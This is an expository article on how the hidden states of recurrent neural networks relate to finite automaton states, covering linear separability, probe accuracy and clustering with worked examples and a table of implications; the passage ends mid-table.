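# Linear separability, classification accuracy and clustering in the hidden states of recurrent neural networks

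## Hidden states and the finite machines they are compared with

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Nothing else passes forward, so this vector must contain everything the network can use about the earlier part of the sequence. Researchers who want to know how a trained network does its task therefore collect its hidden states and look for structure in them. Most of this work concerns three properties: linear separability (whether flat boundaries can divide the hidden states according to what they represent), classification accuracy (how often a classifier correctly predicts what a hidden state represents) and clustering (whether the hidden states form groups of nearby points).

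All of this requires an independent account of what a hidden state represents. That account usually comes from a finite automaton, a much simpler machine that does the same task with a fixed list of states. The two machines can be compared because they have the same overall form.

### The recurrent update

The simplest design in common use comes from Jeffrey Elman of the University of California, San Diego. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, added a set of "context units" to an ordinary network. These units hold a copy of the previous hidden state and feed it back in along with the next input. In present notation the update is

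h_t = g(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_(t-1) is the previous hidden state, W and U are weight matrices, and b is a vector of constants. The function g acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices for g are the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, U and b, and the network uses the same values at every step. Each coordinate of h_t is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron.

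The network needs a readout to turn its hidden state into an answer. A linear readout computes a score by multiplying the hidden state by a vector of weights and adding a constant, and the network accepts the string if the score is positive. If there are more than two possible answers, the readout computes a score for each, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

Two later designs add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell vector, and three gates that control how much new input enters the cell, how much of the cell's old content stays, and how much of its content reaches the output. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) keeps a single vector and has two gates. One controls how much of the old state feeds into a proposed new state, and the other controls how far the proposal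 replaces the old state. An LSTM carries two vectors forward, so its full state is both of them joined end to end. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) treat it this way in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*.

### Automata, equivalent states and the minimal automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts: an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. The strings it accepts make up its language, and the languages finite automata can recognise are the regular languages.

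Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines both automata and recurrent networks as sequential machines, which have a state space, a start state, a transition function and an output function. An automaton's state space is a finite set of states with no distance defined between them, while a network's hidden states are points in a d-dimensional space, where two states can be nearly the same.

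Parity, for example, is the task of accepting a string of zeros and ones if it contains an odd number of ones. An automaton needs two states to do this, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches states when it reads a 1, stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and accepts the string if it ends in Odd.

Other automata recognise the same language. For example, an automaton could count the ones modulo four, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accept in states 1 and 3. This machine is correct but has more states than it needs. Two states are equivalent if, for every string z, the machine either accepts after reading z from both states or rejects after reading z from both. States 0 and 2 are equivalent, as are states 1 and 3, and merging each pair gives back the two-state machine.

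The same test works on strings. Two strings w and v are equivalent for a language under the Nerode relation if, for every continuation z, the strings wz and vz are both in the language or both outside it. For parity, "1" and "10" are equivalent, but "1" and "11" are not, because with the empty continuation only one of them is in the language. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk sets out, a language is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many classes. Every regular language therefore has a minimal automaton with one state for each class, and this automaton is unique apart from the names of its states.

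The analyst's labels therefore come from the language, not from any particular way of programming the task. But the theorem does not specify how a network must do the task. A network could track the count modulo four, or something finer, and still give the right answer every time.

### Making labelled hidden states

To label hidden states, the analyst runs the same string through the network and the automaton, one symbol at a time, and after each symbol stores the network's hidden state together with the automaton's state.

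A network small enough to work by hand shows the procedure. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and the ReLU as its function g. At each step it forms s = h1 − 2·h2 from the old hidden state and then sets

new h1 = max(0, s + x)

new h2 = max(0, s + x − 1)

where x is the symbol, 0 or 1. This is an Elman update in which both rows of W are (1, −2), both entries of U are 1, and b is (0, −1). The readout is h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5, and a positive score means "odd". Starting from (0, 0), the string 1, 0, 1 gives these pairs:

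| Symbol | Hidden state (h1, h2) | Readout score | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | Even |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Odd |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Odd |
| 1 | (2, 1) | −0.5 | Even |

The strings "1" and "10" lead to the same hidden state. The empty string and "101" lead to different hidden states, although both belong to Even. No other hidden states occur in this network, so it acts as a three-state automaton for a two-state task, with (0, 0) and (2, 1) as equivalent states. The mapping from hidden states to labels is therefore many-to-one even in this network. In a trained network with tanh or sigmoid units, hidden states that share a label will usually differ at least slightly, and the analyst has to decide how to interpret the differences.

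Muškardin and colleagues ran 2,000 validation strings through each of their networks. This gave roughly 10,000 different hidden states per network, each labeled with the corresponding automaton state.

### Why researchers use formal languages

A researcher who picks a regular language can write down its minimal automaton and use it to label every hidden state correctly, on as many strings as the experiment needs. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives two other reasons for choosing regular languages as a test bed: the task requires a network to hold state information over indefinitely many steps, and the symbols need no preliminary feature extraction.

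Natural language lacks these labels. Muškardin and colleagues give the example of two film reviews, one calling the movie "great" and the other "awesome". Most people would agree that a network judging sentiment should end up in similar hidden states after both, but nobody has an automaton for English that would supply the correct state after an arbitrary half-finished sentence. An analyst can use human categories such as noun and verb instead, but if the hidden states match them poorly, the states may be disordered or the network may rely on other distinctions. Formal languages remove that ambiguity, but Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that their results on formal languages might not carry over to language processing, and that they could not check this without a formal model of natural language.

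### How the questions arose

Psychologists and computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University did the first cluster analyses. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings from a small grammar. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows. Each of its five letters occurs at two places with different successors, so the network cannot predict well from the current letter alone. After training, it sorted 70,000 random strings into grammatical and ungrammatical without an error.

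The researchers then recorded hidden states and applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar vectors first. The hidden states grouped by grammar node, regardless of the current letter. Within each group, they divided further according to the path that had led to the node, which an automaton does not record. The title of a later paper by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), *Graded State Machines*, suits such a network.

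The evidence was one tree for a small random set of strings, which the researchers read by eye. They also reported, though later accounts often omit it, that networks with more hidden units than the task needed could pass the same tests without hidden states that clearly distinguished the nodes. So perfect task accuracy does not require one group of hidden states per automaton state.

A second warning is that random weights can produce an orderly cluster tree, so the informative part is what training changes. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an earlier conference paper by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, repeated the cluster analysis at several stages of training on a reduced grammar. Before training, the hidden states already grouped by letter, with subdivisions by the preceding letters. After 100 passes through the data, the letters had regrouped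 according to the predictions they shared, and by about 700 passes the two occurrences of the same letter had separated.

Elman applied the method to simple sentences. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a 29-word vocabulary and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. He saved all 27,354 hidden states, averaged them into one vector per word, and clustered the 29 averages. The tree split into nouns and verbs, the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animates into humans and animals, although the input codes carried no information about these categories. In a footnote, however, Elman passed on Tony Plate's caution that averaging over contexts could produce such a tree even without learning, because words of one category occur in similar contexts. His remedy was to cluster the individual hidden states.

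Around 1991, researchers moved from describing the groups of hidden states to using them to extract automata. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues worked with second-order networks, whose weights multiply products of hidden values and input values. They proposed that training divides the space of hidden states into fairly well-separated regions, each corresponding to a state of some automaton. They used these regions to extract an automaton from the trained network, then reduced it to its minimal form. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated their own extraction method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Omlin and Giles later published plots showing visible clusters in the hidden states of a four-neuron network trained to reject strings with three consecutive zeros. They added that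 the clusters tend to be better separated in networks that generalise well to new strings.

Not everyone accepted this assumption. Muškardin and colleagues report that John Kolen warned in 1993 that cutting a continuous space into discrete pieces loses information, and that Zeng and colleagues found in the same year that the clusters became unstable on longer strings. The assumption stayed in use, and Muškardin and colleagues named it the "clustering hypothesis" when they tested it on a large scale. They state it as the claim that hidden states tend to form clusters of semantically similar vectors. The assumption still has practical uses. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) clusters hidden states to build compact rewriting machines for word inflection, pronunciation and historical spelling. It also adds a training penalty that encourages the network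 to behave like a finite-state machine, so its results provide little evidence about how often such clusters arise without the penalty.

The clusters in this hypothesis are clusters of hidden states, not of neurons. In a table with one row per hidden state and one column per neuron, the method groups the rows. Grouping the columns would instead show which neurons tend to be active together. Elman made the related point that the meaning lies in the whole pattern of activation and that a single unit may be uninterpretable alone. In the parity network above, for example, no threshold on a single unit separates Even from Odd. The second unit is 0 both at the start, where the label is Even, and after "1", where it is Odd. The first unit is 0 or 2 for Even and 1 for Odd. The combination h1 − 2·h2 gives the parity exactly.

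After labeling each hidden state with its automaton state, an analyst can test whether flat boundaries separate the hidden states by label. The analyst can also measure how accurately a classifier labels hidden states it was not trained on, and check whether the hidden states form groups when the labels are left out.

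## Separability, accuracy and clustering defined, and which implies which

If a network's hidden states form compact groups, one for each label, with wide gaps between them, then flat boundaries separate the labels, a classifier can label every state correctly, and the groups are clusters. The three properties occur together in this case, but in other cases the states can have some of them without the others, and many inferences from one property to another fail.

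### Linear separability with two labels

An affine score, the kind a linear readout computes, is a function f(h) = w·h + b of the hidden state h, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Two labels A and B are linearly separable if some affine score is positive at every sampled hidden state labeled A and negative at every one labeled B. The boundary, where the score is zero, is a point if the hidden states lie on a line, a line if they lie in a plane, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

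In geometric terms, two labels are linearly separable exactly when the convex hulls of their points have no point in common. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If a separating score exists, the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so the score is positive throughout A's hull and negative throughout B's, and the hulls cannot meet. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, there is a closest pair of points with one in each hull. The hyperplane halfway between these points, perpendicular to the line joining them, separates the two hulls.

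Both forms concern a finite sample. Adding hidden states to the sample can destroy separability but never restore it, so a claim of separability needs a stated sample. For example, *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) reports that every pair of digits is linearly separable in the 10,000 test images, but that 7 of the 45 pairs, including 3 and 5, and 4 and 9, are not separable in the 60,000 training images.

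### Several labels

With several labels, each label j gets its own affine score, f_j(h) = w_j·h + b_j. The labels are linearly separable if some set of these scores ranks the correct label strictly highest for every sampled hidden state. A linear readout also chooses the answer with the highest affine score.

A stricter condition requires, for each label, a single hyperplane that separates it from all the others. Papers name the two conditions differently. Beygelzimer, Pál and colleagues (2019), in *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification*, call the highest-score condition "weak" separability and the stricter one "strong". *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) calls them "multiclass" and "one-vs-all" separability. *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (2017) uses "linear separability" only for the stricter condition, so a paper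 that calls several labels "not linearly separable" may mean only that the stricter condition fails.

The stricter condition implies the weaker one, because it makes the right label's score positive and all the others negative. With two labels the conditions coincide, since f_A − f_B can serve as the single score. With three labels they differ, even on a line. Put label A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, and use these scores:

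| h | Score for A: 0 | Score for B: 2h − 1 | Score for C: 4h − 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | C |

The labels are linearly separable, but no single linear boundary separates B from the other two. An affine score that is negative at 0 and at 2 is also negative at 1, which is halfway between them. A network that kept a count along one direction of its hidden state would fail the stricter test for the same reason, even though a linear readout could distinguish all its counts.

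A looser condition asks only that a hyperplane separates each pair of labels when the other labels are left out. Linear separability implies it, because f_i − f_j separates labels i and j. The converse fails, as six points in the plane show:

- A: (1, 0) and (−2, −2)
- B: (0, 1) and (2, 0)
- C: (−1, −1) and (0, 2)

The line x + 2y = 1.5 separates A from B, the line 3x − y = −1.5 separates B from C, and the line 2x − 3y = 1.5 separates C from A. Suppose three suitable scores existed. Then f_A − f_B would be positive at (1, 0) and negative at (2, 0). An affine function changes at a constant rate along a line, so f_A − f_B would also be positive at (0, 0). By the same argument along the other two rays, f_B − f_C and f_C − f_A would be positive at (0, 0). We would then have f_A > f_B > f_C > f_A at that point, which is impossible.

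The conditions also differ in practice in Hajnal's training images, where the digits 0, 1 and 6 are each separable from every other digit individually, but not from the other nine together. *Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001) illustrates another reason to prefer the highest-score definition. Boundaries drawn between one label and the rest, or between one pair of labels at a time, leave regions where the category is ambiguous. The highest-score rule gives every point one label, except where scores tie.

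### Accuracy and the stray point

Probe accuracy is the fraction of the N hidden states in a sample that a probe labels correctly. A linear probe gives each hidden state the label with the highest affine score. The definitions imply that a sample is linearly separable exactly when some linear probe has 100% accuracy on it.

Hidden states are linearly separable if some linear probe labels them all correctly, even if the probe an analyst fits does not. Muškardin and colleagues fitted linear probes to 1,350 networks by two standard methods, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Logistic regression labeled the hidden states perfectly in 1,235 networks and discriminant analysis in 1,003. So in at least 232 networks, the hidden states were separable but discriminant analysis did not produce a probe that separated them.

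An accuracy just below 100% does not show that the labels are separable. For example, suppose 500 hidden states with label A are spread evenly along a line from −2 to −1, and 499 with label B are spread from 1 to 2. A threshold at 0 separates them. If one more B is added at −1.5, it lies inside A's convex hull, so the labels are no longer separable. The threshold at 0 still classifies 999 of the 1,000 states correctly, and no linear probe can do better. In a sample of N states, one such stray point lowers the best possible accuracy by 1/N, which is one in a million for a million states.

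Borgwardt (2013), in *On Soft Power Diagrams*, found the same fragility with several labels and suggested measuring the smallest share of points that must count as errors. This share is usually more informative than whether the labels are separable. A probe can be useful even when they are not, and a single stray state may come from a rare fault in the network or a labeling error.

### What counts as a cluster

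Separability and accuracy depend on labels, whereas clusters depend only on distances between hidden states. Researchers define clusters in several ways. Ackerman and Dasgupta (2014), in *Incremental Clustering*, give two definitions that are exact enough for proofs. A clustering is "nice" if every point is closer to every other point in its own cluster than to any point outside it. A clustering is "perfect" if the largest distance within any cluster is smaller than the smallest distance between points in different clusters, which also makes it nice.

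Even these strict definitions can allow more than one clustering of the same points. The points 1, 2, 4 and 5 have two nice clusterings into three groups, {1}, {2}, {4, 5} and {1, 2}, {4}, {5}. A set of points has at most one perfect clustering for each number of clusters, but putting every point in its own cluster is always perfect. A claim that hidden states form clusters therefore has little content unless it specifies the number of clusters.

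Stray points can also keep data from meeting these definitions. In the example above, the B at −1.5 is closer to many A states than to any other B. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) relaxes the nice condition by letting the analyst set aside a stated fraction of the points, which here would be 1 in 1,000.

### Separable without clusters: the strip

Labels can be linearly separable without forming distinct clusters. For example, 20 hidden states h could lie at intervals of 0.1 along a line, from −0.95 to 0.95, with those below 0 labeled A and those above 0 labeled B. The score −h separates the labels because it is positive for every A and negative for every B. But the A state at −0.05 is 0.1 from the nearest B and 0.9 from the farthest A.

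The only nice clusterings of the strip are one cluster for all 20 states and one cluster for each state. Suppose two neighbouring states belong to different clusters. Each is 0.1 from a state outside its cluster, and no two states in the strip are closer than that, so neither can share its cluster with another state. Each one's other neighbour must then be in a different cluster too, and the same argument applies along the rest of the strip. The same is true of a wider strip made of evenly spaced rows.

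The strip can also mislead an analyst who runs a clustering algorithm. K-means, a common method, assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. With k = 2, the centres can settle at −0.5 and 0.5, which divides the strip at 0 and matches the labels exactly, although there is no gap. If the labels change at 0.3 instead, they are still separable, but k-means cannot settle on that division, because the means of the two labels are then −0.35 and 0.65 and the A state at 0.25 would be reassigned to B's nearer mean.

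### Clusters without separability: exclusive-or

Suppose four equally large groups of hidden states lie at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each group includes its corner, and all its states are within 0.1 of that corner. The labels follow exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so the groups at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are labelled B and the other two A. States in the same group are at most 0.2 apart and states in different groups are at least 0.8 apart, so the groups form four perfect clusters, each with a single label.

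The labels are not linearly separable, because the convex hulls of the two classes both contain the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5). No linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy. For any four states, one from each group, the segment joining the two As crosses the segment joining the two Bs, so a linear probe misclassifies at least one of the four. The whole sample can be divided into such foursomes, so the probe misclassifies at least a quarter of it. A line that separates one corner from the other three reaches 75%. A probe that finds the nearest of the four corners and looks up its label scores 100%.

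This failure can occur only if the four centres lie in one plane. Suppose a third hidden unit, z, is 1 near the corner (1, 1) and 0 near the other corners. Then the score x + y − 2z − 0.5 is negative for both A groups and positive for both B groups. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* explains that points in general position are separable under any labeling if there are at least as many dimensions as points. An exclusive-or arrangement is therefore a more serious concern when a network has few hidden units or its states occupy few of the available dimensions.

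### One compact group per label implies separability

Clusters imply separability if each label has exactly one cluster. Suppose every state with label j lies within distance r of a centre c_j, and any two centres are more than 2r apart. Let h be a state with label i, and let j be any other label. By the triangle inequality, the distance from c_i to c_j is at most the distance from c_i to h plus the distance from h to c_j. This sum is more than 2r and its first term is at most r, so h is more than r from c_j. Therefore h is closer to its own centre than to any other, and choosing the nearest centre labels every state correctly.

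The nearest-centre rule is also a rule about affine scores. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h − c_j‖² = ‖h‖² − 2c_j·h + ‖c_j‖²

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every label, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest score 2c_j·h − ‖c_j‖². This score is affine in h, which completes the proof. The scores in the earlier table for the labels at 0, 1 and 2 came from this formula.

A distance of 2r between centres guarantees separability but not clusters. With r = 1 and centres at 0 and 2.1, label A could have states at −1 and 1, and label B at 1.1 and 3.1. The A state at 1 is much closer to a B state than to the other A state. If the centres are more than 4r apart, states with different labels are always more than 2r apart and states with the same label never are, so the labels form a perfect clustering. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering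 Algorithm Behavior* (2017) proves that if the centres are at least 4r apart and k-means starts with one centre in each cluster, the clusters cannot lose points to each other. With a poor start, k-means can still settle on the wrong groups even when the clusters are well separated.

If each label forms one cluster of a nice clustering, the labels are linearly separable, even if they don't fit in balls of equal size. Ackerman and Dasgupta observe that any one point from each cluster of a nice clustering can serve as its centre, since every other point in the cluster is closer to it than to a point chosen from another cluster. The same expansion then gives the affine scores.

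### Why the number of clusters per label matters for k-means

When k-means finishes, each state belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, which is equivalent to choosing the largest of k affine scores. If k equals the number of labels and each cluster contains exactly the states with one label, the labels must therefore be linearly separable. It follows that if the labels are not linearly separable, k-means with one cluster per label cannot recover them from any starting point.

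The reverse does not hold, because affine scores can produce regions that the nearest-centre rule cannot. Borgwardt describes these regions as a power diagram, in which each region has a site and a weight. A point belongs to the region where its squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. This is the nearest-centre rule when the weights are equal, but unequal weights shift the boundaries and can reproduce the cut at 0.3 in the strip.

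When there are more clusters than labels, accurate clustering no longer requires linear separability, because several clusters can share a label and their combined region need not be convex. For example, k-means with k = 4 can find the four exclusive-or groups, and the analyst can then label each one. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, write that k-means will "generally" not find accurate clusters if linear separation fails. This is strictly true only when each label has one cluster.

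In the 1,350 trained networks mentioned above, k-means matched the automaton states perfectly in 49 cases when it had one cluster per state, and in 783 when it had eight times as many. Networks can also have several clusters per state by design. The 2023 paper builds networks directly from automata, with one dense cluster for each pair of automaton state and input symbol, so a parity network built this way would have four clusters for its two states.

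### Changing the coordinates

Replacing each hidden state h with u = M h, where M is an invertible matrix, preserves linear separability. The matrix might rotate the states, stretch some directions or combine several units. If f(h) = w·h + b is one of the original scores, then (w M⁻¹)·u + b is an affine score in the new coordinates with the same value at every state.

Clusters may not survive, because M can change which states are close together. The parity network from the previous section shows this with only three hidden states:

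| After reading | Label | Original (h1, h2) | First unit × 0.1 | (h1 − 2·h2, 0.1·h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Even | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | Odd | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | Even | (2, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0, 0.1) |

In the original coordinates, the two Even states are about 2.24 apart, while the start state is only 1 from Odd. The best clustering into two therefore incorrectly groups the start state with Odd. Shrinking the first unit brings these two states ten times closer. In the last column, the two Even states are 0.1 apart and Odd is at least 1 from both, so the two clusters match the labels exactly.

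The network can behave identically in all three versions. It reads its hidden state through the recurrent weights W and the readout weights v. If it stores u instead of h, it can use W M⁻¹ and v M⁻¹ as its reading weights. Since W M⁻¹ u = W h, and likewise for the readout, every later computation receives the same numbers as before. The new update is

u_t = M g(W M⁻¹ u_(t−1) + U x_t + b)

In general this needs an extra multiplication by M after the function g, which an Elman network does not have, but an Elman network is enough for the middle version. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and constant by 0.1, and its outgoing weights by 10, gives the same readout score on every string, because the ReLU of 0.1z is 0.1 times the ReLU of z. The hyperbolic tangent lacks this property and keeps every unit between −1 and 1, so the original coordinates of a tanh network are less arbitrary.

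Even then, Euclidean distance can misrepresent how differently two hidden states affect the network's outputs. Every part of the parity network that reads the hidden state uses only h1 − 2·h2. The two Even states are far apart but have the same value of this combination, so they lead to the same outputs. The start state and Odd are much closer together but produce opposite outputs. Distance between hidden states is good evidence about their meaning only if the directions that contribute to it also affect later outputs.

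Rotations leave all distances unchanged, and multiplying every coordinate by the same number preserves nice and perfect clusterings. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) treats the second property, scale invariance, as a requirement for a clustering method. Methods with a fixed radius do not meet it. DBSCAN, which links points within a set distance of each other, matched the automaton states perfectly in 185 of the 1,350 networks at a radius of 0.25 and in 639 at a radius of 1.5. Dividing every hidden value by six would have the same effect as that increase in radius. Analysts who report clusters should therefore state the coordinates and scale, and check whether the clusters remain after reasonable changes to both.

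### Table of implications

| If this holds | does this follow? | Answer | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperplane splits each label from all the rest | The labels are linearly separable | Yes | The right score is positive and the others are negative |
| The labels are linearly separable | One hyperplane splits each label from all the rest | No | Labels at 0, 1 and 2 on a line |
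| The labels are linearly separable | Every pair of labels is separable | Yes | The difference between two scores separates the pair |
| Every pair of labels is separable | The labels are linearly separable | No | The six points in the plane |
| The labels are linearly separable | Some linear probe has 100% accuracy on the sample, and vice versa | Yes | Both statements describe the same scores |
| A linear probe has 99.9% accuracy | The labels are linearly separable | No | One stray point among 1,000 |
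| The labels are linearly separable | Each label forms a cluster | No | The strip |
| Every cluster contains one label | The labels are linearly separable | No | Exclusive-or |
| Each label forms one nice cluster | The labels are linearly separable | Yes | Any state from each cluster can serve as its centre |
| Each label lies in a ball of radius r, with centres more than 2r apart | The labels are linearly separable | Yes | The triangle inequality and the nearest-centre scores |
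| K-means with one cluster per label matches the labels | The labels are linearly separable | Yes | The nearest-centre rule uses affine scores |
| K-means with one cluster per label matches the labels | There are gaps between the labels | No | The strip cut at 0 |
| The labels are linearly separable | K-means with one cluster per label can match them | No | The strip cut at 0.3 |
| The labels are separable in one coordinate system | They are separable after any invertible linear change | Yes | Replace w with w M⁻¹ |
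| Each label forms a cluster in one coordinate system | Each does so after any invertible linear change | No | The parity network, going from the last column back to the original |

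## What holds before anything is measured

Some results about hidden states are certain before an analyst collects any data, because they follow from the form of the readout, the network's task accuracy, or the small random weights that training usually starts with. A result that would hold in any network of the same design, or in any network that gets the answers right, is not evidence about how a particular network does the task.

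### A linear readout separates the network's own answers

A linear readout accepts or rejects according to the sign of an affine function of the hidden state, so it is itself a linear probe. It separates the hidden states at which the network accepts from those at which it rejects, whether the weights are trained or random.

The network's readout is itself a linear probe, so the best linear probe for membership in the language is at least as accurate as the network on the same strings. For example, if the network answers correctly on 97% of a sample, some linear probe has at least 97% accuracy. If it answers correctly on every string, the readout's score separates the strings in the language from those outside it.

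Applying a sigmoid to the readout's score does not affect linear separability. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004) applied a logistic sigmoid to each output, but the sigmoid increases with the score, so an output above one half still means a positive score. An LSTM's readout usually ignores the cell vector, and a linear probe on the full state can do the same by giving that vector zero weight. If the readout has a nonlinear layer of its own, correct classification does not guarantee that the hidden states are linearly separable.

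In parity, the two state labels are the same as the two answers. Every network that solves parity with a linear readout therefore has linearly separable automaton states, so perfect linear probe accuracy provides no information beyond the task accuracy.

A working readout does not show that all the states of a larger automaton are linearly separable. Consider the language of strings without three consecutive zeros, which Omlin and Giles used. Its minimal automaton has three accepting states, for strings that end in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, and one rejecting state that it never leaves. Of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten, 274, 149 and 81 lead to the accepting states, and 520 to the rejecting state. The readout separates only the 520 rejected strings from the rest. But a linear probe can use the readout's score to label every rejected string "rejecting state" and every accepted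 string "no final zeros". It then labels 520 + 274 = 794 strings correctly, or 77.5%, without any information about the differences between the accepting states.

The readout guarantees more in networks that predict the next symbol. Suppose a network has one affine score per symbol, positive if that symbol may come next and negative if not, and let the label of a hidden state be its set of permitted symbols. For each possible set, add the scores of the symbols in the set and subtract the scores of the others. At any hidden state, every term in the correct set's sum is positive, and any other set makes at least one of those terms negative, so the correct set has the highest sum. Because the sums are affine, the labels are linearly separable. A test of separability is therefore informative only for automaton states that permit the same next symbols but differ in what they permit later.

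### Correct answers require different hidden states

If a network is right on every string, it must also have different hidden states for any two strings w and v that lead to inequivalent automaton states, even when the correct answer for w and v is the same. By the definition of inequivalence, there is a continuation z for which exactly one of wz and vz is in the language. Suppose w and v had the same hidden state. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol, so the hidden states would stay equal throughout z. The network would then give wz and vz the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

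van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use the central step of this proof to extract automata from networks. They treat two strings with the same hidden vector as one state, because no later input can make the network respond to them differently.

The proof uses only the answers to wz and vz, and z can be short. In a minimal automaton with n states, where n is at least 2, any two states have a continuation of at most n − 2 symbols that distinguishes them. Grouping the states by whether they accept gives two groups. Each time the allowed continuations get one symbol longer, at least one group splits, until every state is alone, because if one extra symbol splits nothing, longer continuations will not either. So a network that is right on all strings up to length N must have different hidden states for any two strings of length N − n + 2 or less that lead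 to different automaton states.

It follows that some decoder can recover the automaton state from the hidden state. The network itself provides one. For the language without three consecutive zeros, the analyst can copy a hidden state, run the network from it on three continuations, and look up the answers:

| What the string contains | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final zeros | accept | accept | accept |
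| One final zero | accept | accept | reject |
| Two final zeros | accept | reject | reject |
| Three consecutive zeros | reject | reject | reject |

(The first three rows are for strings that do not contain three consecutive zeros.)

This decoder runs up to two further updates, each with its own nonlinear function, so nothing guarantees that a linear probe could replace it. A variant of the parity network from the first section shows that a linear probe can fail even when the network makes no errors. Add a third symbol, #, and accept a string if it ends in # and contains an odd number of ones. The minimal automaton has three states: Even, Odd, and Odd immediately after #, which is the only accepting one. The network has four hidden units. It forms P = h1 − 2·h2 from the old hidden state and sets

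new h1 = max(0, P + h3)

new h2 = max(0, P + h3 − 1)

new h3 = 1 if the symbol is 1, otherwise 0

new h4 = 1 if the symbol is #, otherwise 0

The readout score is P + h4 − 1.5, computed from the new values. The network adds each symbol to the parity one step late, so P is the parity of everything before the last symbol. This delay causes no errors, because the answer depends on parity only after a #, which is not a one. But four short strings give the following hidden states:

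| String | Hidden state (h1, h2, h3, h4) | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Even |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Odd |
| 10 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Odd |
| 11 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Even |

The four states are in the exclusive-or arrangement. The two Even states and the two Odd states have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), so no linear probe can label all four correctly. A linear probe would succeed one symbol later, after the network has read # and updated once more. A decoder therefore certainly exists for a network that solves its task, and only the decoder's form is worth investigating.

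### Contraction groups strings by their last symbols

Clusters can also come for free, even in a network that gets nothing right. For a symbol s, let f_s(h) be the hidden state that follows h when the network reads s. The network is contractive if there is a constant C below 1 such that, for every symbol and every two hidden states h and h′,

‖f_s(h) − f_s(h′)‖ ≤ C ‖h − h′‖

Suppose two strings begin differently but end with the same k symbols. Before the shared symbols, their hidden states are at most D apart, where D is the diameter of the state space, the largest distance between any two points in it. Each shared symbol multiplies the distance by at most C, so after all k symbols the distance is at most C^k D. In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén call the result a Markovian organisation of the state space, after Markov models,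 which predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones.

Small weights are enough to make an Elman network contractive. C can be the largest factor by which the recurrent matrix W stretches any vector, times the steepest slope of the function g. That slope is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková used logistic networks with 16 hidden units and random initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Such a matrix typically stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2.3, so C is about 0.58. The hidden values lie between 0 and 1, so D is the square root of 16, or 4. Two strings that share their last ten symbols then lead to hidden states less than 0.02 apart.

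A single unit is enough to show the effect. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén describe a class of machines whose state is a weighted average of the previous state and the current input. With a weight of 0.4 on the past, the update is

h_t = 0.4 h_(t−1) + 0.6 x_t

where x_t is 0 or 1 and the unit starts at 0.5. Here C is 0.4 and D is 1. If the last symbol is 0, the state lies in [0, 0.4], and if it is 1, the state lies in [0.6, 1]. Each range splits again according to the symbol before, and each part contains strings of both parities:

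| Last two symbols | Range of h | An Even string | An Odd string |
|---|---|---|---|
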